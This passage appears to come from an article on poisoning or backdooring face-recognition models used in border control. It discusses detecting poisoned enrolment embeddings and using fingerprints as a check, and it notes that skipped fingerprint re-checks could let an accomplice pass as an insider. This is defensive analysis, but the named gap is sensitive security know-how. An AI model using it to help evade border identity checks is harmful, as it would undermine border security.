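Operators can also look for suspicious enrolments. Le Roux and colleagues suggest research into how to recognise poisoned embeddings, and agencies that hold several photographs of the same person could help by comparing them. A strong trigger may move an insider's embedding so far that the new photograph no longer matches the older ones. Haircuts, ageing and bad lighting also lower similarity, so a mismatch would be a reason for an officer to look at the photographs rather than proof of an attack.

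Fingerprints provide a check that doesn't depend on the face network. The Entry/Exit System stores them, and CBP takes them when it first encounters most foreign visitors. Where CBP has introduced face comparison, though, it may choose not to take them again on later trips. This saves travellers time, but an accomplice who matched the insider's face might never have to match the insider's fingerprints.
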